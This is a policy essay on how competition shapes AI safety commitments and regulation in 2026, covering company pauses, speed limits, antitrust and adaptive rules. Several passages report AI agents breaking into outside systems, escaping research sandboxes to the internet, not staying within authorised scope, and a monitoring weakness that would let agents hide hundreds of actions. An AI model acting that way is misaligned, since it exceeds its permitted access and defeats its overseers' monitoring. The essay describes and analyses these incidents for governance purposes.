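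Marginal risk is the right test for a single release, but it can mislead when several developers apply it in turn. If each publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, they may eventually release one that nobody would have published in a single step. Competition makes this more likely, because a developer whose rival has just published a model has a commercial reason to publish its own and can argue that doing so adds little risk.

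Supporters of openness worry more about mistaken bans and concentrated power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if governments restrict access to the best models, the few companies and officials who keep access will gain dangerous power over everyone else. The June block is a good example of what he feared. An official signed one letter, and hundreds of millions of people lost a model without a hearing or any published evidence. The block would not have affected a hospital or newspaper running open weights on its own machines. Some of Anthropic's defenders suspected that the government acted out of spite. If they were right, open copies would have protected users from an abuse of power as well as from a mistake.

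Open weights let people keep using a model despite a ban, whether or not the ban is justified. They also spread power less widely than the word "open" suggests. Most people cannot afford to run a model that needs thirteen H100s, and only a few companies can train the next generation of models, so those companies and their governments still decide what everyone else gets.

Because a block on a hosted model is easy to lift, the case for hosting a model before publishing it is strongest when the model can do something dangerous that no published model can. For models that add little to what is already available, a compulsory delay would make users wait and protect almost nobody. It is hard to tell before release which kind a new model is, and Amazon, Anthropic and the government could not agree on this even after they had all seen the same report.

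Competition between the United States and China makes open models more valuable as insurance but also less reliable. A European company that switched from Fable 5 to Kimi K3 in 2026 can keep its copy of K3 whatever either government decides. But if China adopts its draft, the company may need the Chinese government's permission to get Kimi K4.

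## Safety commitments by competing AI companies

A company can change its own safety rules faster than any government can change a law, because it doesn't need outside approval. A developer can therefore easily try a cautious approach and drop it when a competitor catches up. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise because of its competitors. Between August and November, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work that no law required them to stop.

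### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Scaling here means training more capable models. If tests had shown that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Anthropic could not yet protect the model's weights from theft, it would have had to fix its security before going further, whatever OpenAI or Google was doing.

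The first version of Anthropic's promise let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 the company added in a footnote that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

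Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned the exception into a general condition. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a "significant lead" over a competitor. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead. If two evenly matched developers follow this rule, neither will pause, even if each would be willing to stop if the other did. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the lead also limits how cautious the leader can be.

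Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the results of tests for dangerous abilities had been less clear than it had hoped, and that one company could hardly achieve the strongest security measures alone. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work.

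Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that he understood the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm because there is no fixed point at which the company must stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar doubt about Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out, he writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

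Kaplan's argument works only if Anthropic does more for safety by staying in the race than by leaving it. Even then, the lead condition removes the promise when competitors are close, which is when it would have mattered most, because a company far ahead gives up little by pausing. But the old promise may have been worth less than it seemed. Anthropic never announced a pause under it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it under pressure.

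Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has included a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

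OpenAI's clause depends on what a competitor has released, which outsiders can examine, while Anthropic's condition depends on how close a competitor is, which is partly a guess about unreleased models. Both could let safety standards fall step by step, as the test of marginal risk can with open-weight models.

### Work the companies stopped in 2026

The autumn pauses followed incidents in which AI agents entered systems they had no permission to enter.

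| Decision | Trigger | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of models it is preparing for release (August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Training resumed, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
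| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indefinite | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Training had not begun by early December |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving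 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models after its September pause, but it now trains them with no internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and that some reached the live internet. After the July attack, the company had kept a few connections for purposes such as recording results. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

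The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that programmers had fixed the cause in the source code in February without realising it was dangerous, and nobody had released a new version. The pause therefore helped people outside OpenAI too, but only because OpenAI used the eleven days to search for weaknesses.

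Anthropic's later delay was less reactive. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as denying that any security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that it will wait beyond January if that work is not good enough. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued.

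On public measures, Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI that month, so it probably had no lead that would have triggered its own policy, but it delayed the run anyway. Anthropic still acted cautiously under the weaker written promise, which left the decision entirely to its leaders.

Both companies kept selling better models. A company can improve a product while pausing research on its successor, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it postponed pretraining. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and cites the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

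### Whether competitors gained

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. There is little public evidence of this. In September the testing company Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 53 on its combined index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The pause can't explain that gap, because Opus 5.5 came out two days after OpenAI's agent reached the chatbot. By mid-November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable 5.2 on the same index and equal to it on Epoch AI's.

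OpenAI might have been ahead without the pause, and index points are a crude measure. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and kept using Opus 5.5. *AI #196* reports remarkably positive reactions to Google's new Gemini model, Neon, so Google may also have gained, but nobody has shown that the pause helped Google train Neon.

Even if all of OpenAI's research had stopped during both pauses, the company would have lost 25 days (14 + 11), or about a seventh of a six-month lead over China. If an American competitor were level with OpenAI, 25 days could decide which company released the better model that month, but release dates often vary by more than that for ordinary reasons. The pauses show that a leading company can survive a pause of a few weeks, which is much less than the year or two that Amodei would like to gain.

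How much the six-week delay hurts Anthropic won't be clear until the model's original release date. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public in November, after warning buyers that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, reports that the shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though they may have risen for another reason. Mynavi News notes that his essay also described how quickly Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

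### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In the sequel to his September essay, Amodei announced the delay and proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. He fears that with no people involved, this process would run faster than anyone could check it.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the terms of an initial experiment at Anthropic. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, researchers can study the model and, once they have checked it, may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait about 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period.

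The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose that it makes research x times as fast as the previous model did. During a wait of w days the company carries on with the old model, and does work that would have taken w/x days with the new one. It therefore loses

w × (1 − 1/x)

days of research at the new speed.

| Speed of research with the new model | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
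|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old | 2.8 days | 18 days |
| Twice the old | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times the old | 12.6 days | 81 days |

A company loses little by keeping to the limit while each model is only slightly better at research than the last. It would gain most by breaking its promise when self-improvement is fast, which is the situation the limit is meant for. Only Anthropic has adopted its version of the limit, so a competitor just behind the frontier would not have to wait at all.

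Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six of the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic wants the law to require would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is about what Amodei hopes to gain. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to Anthropic's current practice than to its proposed law. Amodei calls the experiment a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he may lengthen the wait over time.

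### Attempts to slow everyone together

If caution puts an AI company at a disadvantage only because its competitors carry on, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They were asking for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, had proposed reaching an international agreement before imposing strict domestic rules, but now thinks it may be good to start domestically.

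Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI promised to match it, and both companies have since begun to let evaluators in.

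On Amodei's account of a "race to the top", competition for staff can make AI companies more cautious, even though competition for customers makes them hurry. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice as a result. Zvi likes this mechanism but doubts that its benefits outweigh the harm, because Anthropic also encourages its competitors to build more powerful systems faster, and he considers even its best safety practices inadequate.

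OpenAI wants companies to agree on measurements before they agree on limits. In June, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to his staff in September about a joint voluntary pause. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports across countries. The November essay adds that developers should prove their safeguards work before crossing agreed capability limits, so that a careful company would not fall behind. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that OpenAI names no one to enforce the limits, whereas Amodei wants an agency with the power to stop a training run.

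On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called the approach "self-policing". The accord covers more competitors than any one company's own promises do, but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

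| Measure | Legally binding? | Dependence on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No | It promises a pause only with a significant lead |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | It allows changes after a competitor's unsafe release |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Anthropic began alone, and OpenAI followed |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | None |
| White House accord | No | Six companies signed, but any can ignore it |
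| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Only if legislators adopt it | It would apply to all leading developers |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, but Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with it, so a breach of Anthropic's scaling policy would not necessarily break the law. Any wider obligation depends on the next Congress and the states.

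### Agreements that may be illegal

Competing AI companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release fewer products, or to release them later, closely resembles a cartel. A good motive may not protect the companies. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this justification.

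*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four ways for developers to stop when a model shows dangerous abilities:

1. Each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. Developers hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails its tests.
4. The law requires tests and a pause.

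Agreements between competitors to hold back carry the most antitrust risk. A company that holds back alone, as Anthropic did with its delay and OpenAI with its pauses, takes the least legal risk but puts itself at a disadvantage. A law binding all companies would remove both the antitrust risk and the disadvantage, but a legislature would have to pass it. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Officials could provide some of that support without a new statute, since the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan.

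Antitrust law also protects people from a mistaken pause. A few large companies could use a safety agreement to shut out a new competitor or keep charging high prices for old models. In its essay, OpenAI credits competition with giving customers a choice and preventing concentrated power. An agreement whose terms a public agency set and had to renew would be less likely to serve the companies' interests than a private one.

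### Promises that competitors cannot check

A company that pauses also needs to know whether its competitors have paused. OpenAI complained that it had to decide about its September pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Training happens inside private data centres, so a competitor can announce that it has slowed down without doing so.

Embedded evaluators could solve much of this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But according to Zvi, the companies have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. In October, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, reported that their earlier trial review of OpenAI had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it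 had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this.

Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI proposes to base its limits partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of N pieces, and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability p each time, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

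Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In it, Pachocki asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress.

Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies cut text into pieces differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,000, a perplexity of 8 for the first corresponds to about 15 for the second. Developers could correct for this by measuring the error per letter on an agreed text. Pachocki also concedes that the scores would still miss gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's published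 figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. An evaluator inside each company could run the same test on both sets of models, if the companies allowed it.

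## Rules written to be revised

The NIH corrected its gene-splicing guidelines quickly once it had a procedure for changing them. Several lawyers and economists want governments to build similar procedures into AI policy from the start, so that rules that prove too strict or too lax are easier to correct. A country competing with others might reject these proposals because they slow its developers, or adopt them and then be too afraid of a rival to use them.

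### Prepare now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should put off heavy rules for AI and meanwhile acquire the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well if they have to. They make four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI may change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle the risks.
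3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building capable institutions takes years, so governments can't wait for the technology to arrive.

If all four hold, almost any sum is worth spending on preparation. Winter and Bullock accept that a measure might have a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because a 5% chance of improving a change on that scale would still repay the money many times over. The only costs they take seriously are costs to innovation, so they choose measures that ask little of developers:

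- Developers publish their safety plans, send more sensitive information to the government, and later submit to independent audits.
- The law protects employees who report a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects only some of them, mainly those whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.
- Government experts test new models and share the results securely with other agencies and allies.
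- Officials write standards for protecting model weights from theft.
- Agencies hire technical experts faster and pay them more.
- Regulators, rather than legislators, define which models a law covers, and update the definition.
- Congress does not override state laws until it has decided on a federal approach.

The burden on developers would be light. Under the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months, according to Winter and Bullock. No country would lose a six-month lead by requiring such reports. Governments would find hiring more difficult, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as its American equivalent, and Winter and Bullock consider even Britain's funding far too little.

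Competition is therefore not a major obstacle while governments are only preparing, but it becomes one when the reports reveal a danger and somebody has to slow a developer down. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would make that possible, and better-informed officials might be just as reluctant to do it.

### Waiting as a decision

Winter and Bullock assume a government that holds back now can still act later. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain how this assumption can be wrong. When many systems affect one another, harm can spread faster than evidence about it, so the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. In a pandemic, for example, closing borders early may contain a disease that officials barely understand, but may achieve little if they wait for much better data.

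This objection is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are published, and much weaker for a hosted chatbot that gives bad advice. Government testing would help if it revealed a danger while the developer still had the only copy of a model. But somebody would need the legal power to stop publication, and most of Winter and Bullock's measures provide information rather than the power to act. In arguing against a federal ban on state AI laws, they point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. That also counts against any plan that relies on Congress to act after a warning. To keep the option of stopping a release, legislators would have to create the power before they knew whether anyone would need it.

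Delaying regulation can also cause problems without a catastrophe. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare the delay to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. When Congress does not write a law for a new technology, officials stretch laws meant for something else. American privacy law developed this way. In 1988 Congress protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee, but it never passed a comprehensive privacy law for companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency instead of more piecemeal fixes. Creating one would be a much larger commitment than most of Winter and Bullock's measures, and the benefits would take years to appear.

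### Powers in the wrong hands

Officials who have a power may look for reasons to use it, and a government could use it against its opponents. Because of these risks, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War in which, they write, the government seemed to be abusing its authority to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they concede that in a real emergency a government might need these powers, such as the power to make a company change a dangerous model.

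Their answer is to favour abilities that are hard to abuse, supervised by elected officials. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Favouring abilities that are hard to abuse works well for testing and hiring, since good safety evaluations are difficult to use for oppression, but it doesn't settle who should be able to stop a release.

The block on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that keeping such a power out of statute does not prevent its use. The Commerce Department had no AI statute, so it used export law and settled the dispute privately. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A statute could require written reasons and a prompt court hearing, and make any block expire after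 30 days unless officials produced their evidence. None of these limits existed in June, though a determined president might get around them.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so inaction ends the law instead of preserving it. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting a law, independently of one another. A permanent law is repealed only if all three oppose it, so it has a 97% chance of surviving (1 − 0.3³). A law that expires is renewed only if all three support it, so it has a 34% chance (0.7³). An expiry date makes a mistaken restriction easier to remove, but it also lets a company end a good rule by persuading just one of the three to block renewal.

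In practice legislators often renew such laws with little thought. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft, except in response to serious accidents or near misses. Congress has extended this "learning period" several times, partly because companies argued that there had been too few flights to learn from. The latest extension runs to January 2028, by which time the pause will have lasted 23 years.

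An expiry date works better if new evidence emerges before that date. Congress repeatedly renewed the section of the Patriot Act that the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and when the section expired in June 2015, Congress renewed it only in a form that ended bulk collection.

Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024, which required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in some circumstances, was due to expire after a year. In 2025 legislators extended it to 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement. The deadline at least made them revisit the act, though a year was too short to learn much about the law's effects.

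A scheduled review is gentler, because the law continues whatever the reviewers find. In 2006 the EU required telecommunications companies to store records of their customers' calls and internet connections. The directive told the European Commission to evaluate the results by September 2010. The Commission reported seven months late that countries were applying the rules unevenly. It promised to propose changes but never did, and in 2014 the EU's highest court struck the directive down for violating people's privacy. The review had found problems three years earlier, but there was no automatic consequence if the Commission failed to act on them.

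California's SB 53 has the same weakness. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations. Kolt and colleagues examined how four prominent AI frameworks can be adapted, including the EU's AI Act and China's generative AI rules, and found that none specified what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every contingency. But if officials don't say in advance what evidence would change their minds, they can always call the evidence insufficient.

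The EU's Digital Omnibus passed in time because the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied within days. Legislators could create a similar deadline for reviews by having a reviewer's recommendation take effect after six months unless they vote against it.

### Trials that leave out the hard cases

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product on real customers under supervision, usually with some relief from the ordinary rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox for financial technology in 2016. It accepted 24 of the first 69 applicants, and 18 of those 24 began testing. A year later, it reported that about 90% of the firms that finished had continued towards a wider launch. The authority had chosen these firms and watched them closely, which may partly explain the high rate. It also found that small companies struggled to recruit enough customers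 for a useful test.

Small trials miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of showing no such harm. If ten million people then used the chatbot, about 1,000 of them would be seriously harmed. Careless developers are also unlikely to volunteer for supervision. One of the first companies to join Utah's AI sandbox offered a mental health chatbot for teenagers and wanted the state's guidance on how to run it safely. Regulators could learn from that company what a cooperative developer can do, but little about less cooperative ones.

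Europe also has a timing problem. After the Omnibus, EU countries have until August 2027 to open their AI sandboxes, and the main high-risk duties begin that December. Four months is hardly enough time to run a trial, let alone amend a law based on the results.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Legislators can also write a duty that begins only when a model reaches a certain level of ability or computing power. This exempts weaker models, but the threshold quickly becomes outdated. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a new desktop computer for graphic designers, exceeded an American limit intended for supercomputers, which applied to exports to about fifty countries, including China and Russia. The Clinton administration had already decided to raise the limit, but a 1997 law required a 180-day wait while Congress considered the change, so the old limit applied to the G4 for several months.

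AI thresholds can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing models that have become dangerous. Winter and Bullock cite the $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek had built R1 on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete, and that changing it would have taken a new bill. This somewhat overstates the case, because the $6 million leaves out earlier research and the bill would still have covered the most expensive American models. But capable models still fall below the thresholds. Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in 2026, although no Chinese developer had yet trained a model with the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 begins to apply.

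An agency could update a number in a rule much faster than a legislature could, although American courts have recently limited how much Congress can delegate. The EU's AI Act allows some such updates. But legislators wrote its focus on models instead of companies into the law, and developers often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one.

A threshold based on what a model can do would go out of date more slowly than one based on its cost. But it depends on tests, and Anthropic gave unclear test results as one reason for weakening its promise to pause.

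### How fast to go while learning

All these devices depend on somebody learning something useful before the next decision. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about the right pace for AI, mainly because they disagree about where that knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If so, the disaster comes after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times what the affected sectors produce. Half of the sectors using the technology by then can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the initial probability is μ and a disaster, where there is to be one, arrives at a rate of λ per year, the probability after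 t quiet years is

μe^(−λt) / (1 − μ + μe^(−λt))

With μ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, so the least dangerous sectors go first. In this example, the last sector should switch after about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and after almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. The wait is longer in the second case because a more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its benefits grow so fast that a delay matters less. Where the possible damage is small, faster improvement justifies earlier use.

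These results depend on people learning at the same rate whether one sector or all of them use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm becomes visible only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also does 30 of damage each time. If everyone uses it in the first period, the expected result is 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5, but people will then know for certain whether it is harmful. If they can stop at that point, the second period is worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, and the total is 6. In this example, society should therefore adopt AI at once, even though it expects a small loss at first.

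If nobody can stop, adopting AI everywhere is worth −0.5 twice, or −1. A partial start is better. Say that a fraction x of possible users adopt it first, that they discover any harm with probability x, and that everyone else follows if they find none. The total is then

−0.5 + 6.5x − 7x²

which is highest, at about 1, when x is 46%. So when use is irreversible, the need to learn pushes society to start and the fear of being stuck limits how far it goes. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans accordingly recommended small experiments over a pause.

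Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman fear that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that the chatbots harm learning. Gans replies in effect that laboratory tests could not have revealed this harm, because it depends on how millions of pupils and teachers change their habits. Both could be right, in which case trials in some schools make more sense than a ban or a national programme. But laboratory tests can reveal a good deal about whether a model might help someone make a weapon, and learning about that danger from use would be a terrible method.

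*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares more about the gains or less about the harm. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and revises it as evidence arrives from use or the passage of time. Below that maximum, the company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes.

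They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any bad news that makes it slow down voluntarily would also make the regulator want it to slow down. The regulator therefore needs to restrain the company only when the company wants to go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposed a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments. Under the newer scheme, the regulator also never has a reason to abandon its policy halfway, which is unusual for rules about the future.

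| Model | How people discover harm | Can they go back? | Best pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Often not | Slow, then faster |
| Gans | By using the technology | Yes | Immediate, unless harm is too likely |
| Gans | By using the technology | No | A partial start |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both | No | Up to a limit that moves with the evidence |

None of these models includes a rival country, and adding one would change them in different ways. If a rival adopts AI first, other countries can learn by watching it, which fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that learning doesn't require using AI. But the rival also takes some of the gains, which makes a delay of decades much harder to defend. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model keeps its promises because its aims never change, but a real government may raise the limit out of fear of a rival, with no new evidence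 about safety. None of the models covers who should set the limit or how anyone would enforce it.

### Paying private regulators

Government experts may never keep up with the companies they supervise. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and companies must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet the targets. Competition gives these regulators a reason to invent better tests when AI models change. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) extended the race model by Han and colleagues to find out when this works.

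How the government pays regulators matters most. Suppose that good testing costs a regulator 1, and that AI companies behave safely only when they see that their regulator is good. If the government pays a bounty of 5 for each unsafe company caught, a good regulator catches nobody, because the companies it regulates behave safely, and it loses 1. A careless regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing, so more regulators become careless and companies stop behaving safely. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. With a fee of 2, a good regulator earns 1 after paying for testing, and a careless one earns nothing once the government discovers what it missed.

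The last condition is hard to meet because the government must be able to find failures that its licensed experts missed. A regulatory market therefore can't replace the public staff that Winter and Bullock want to hire. Bova and colleagues also found that these markets can slow companies down unnecessarily when the real risk is low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time. In the simulations, the markets still balanced the two dangers better than direct government regulation did.

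American states have begun to use outside checkers, as in Illinois's audits, and California will soon approve organisations that verify AI risks. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. They object that FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law under a federal agency, while AI has no comparable law or agency. They also describe a leaked bill that Anthropic had shared with legislators, under which developers would pay the evaluators of their models. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. If developers can also choose their evaluator, competition may favour the most lenient one, unless the government punishes leniency as Bova and colleagues suggest.

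### Somewhere else to go

A government may discover its mistake and have the power to correct it, but lack a workable alternative. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) separates these problems. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that evidence of an error reaches somebody who can order a correction. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists. A ministry may be legally free to leave its cloud provider, but it would have to rewrite its programs, move its data and retrain its staff while continuing to serve the public. Tran reviewed 72 sources on national AI strategies and related subjects, but does not claim that the selection is complete. He found that international statistics measure a country's resources fairly well but rarely cover its ability to correct a decision or leave a supplier.

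Sunset clauses, reviews and delegated powers strengthen the authority to correct mistakes, but they don't preserve alternatives, and the loss of alternatives was the bigger obstacle for American nuclear power. Gans expects a similar problem with AI. Developers compete on the same benchmarks and for the same customers, so they concentrate on a few designs, and by the time a design proves harmful the others may be too far behind to replace it. He suggests public funding for neglected approaches while the popular one is still winning, which during a race means giving money and chips to designs that are behind.
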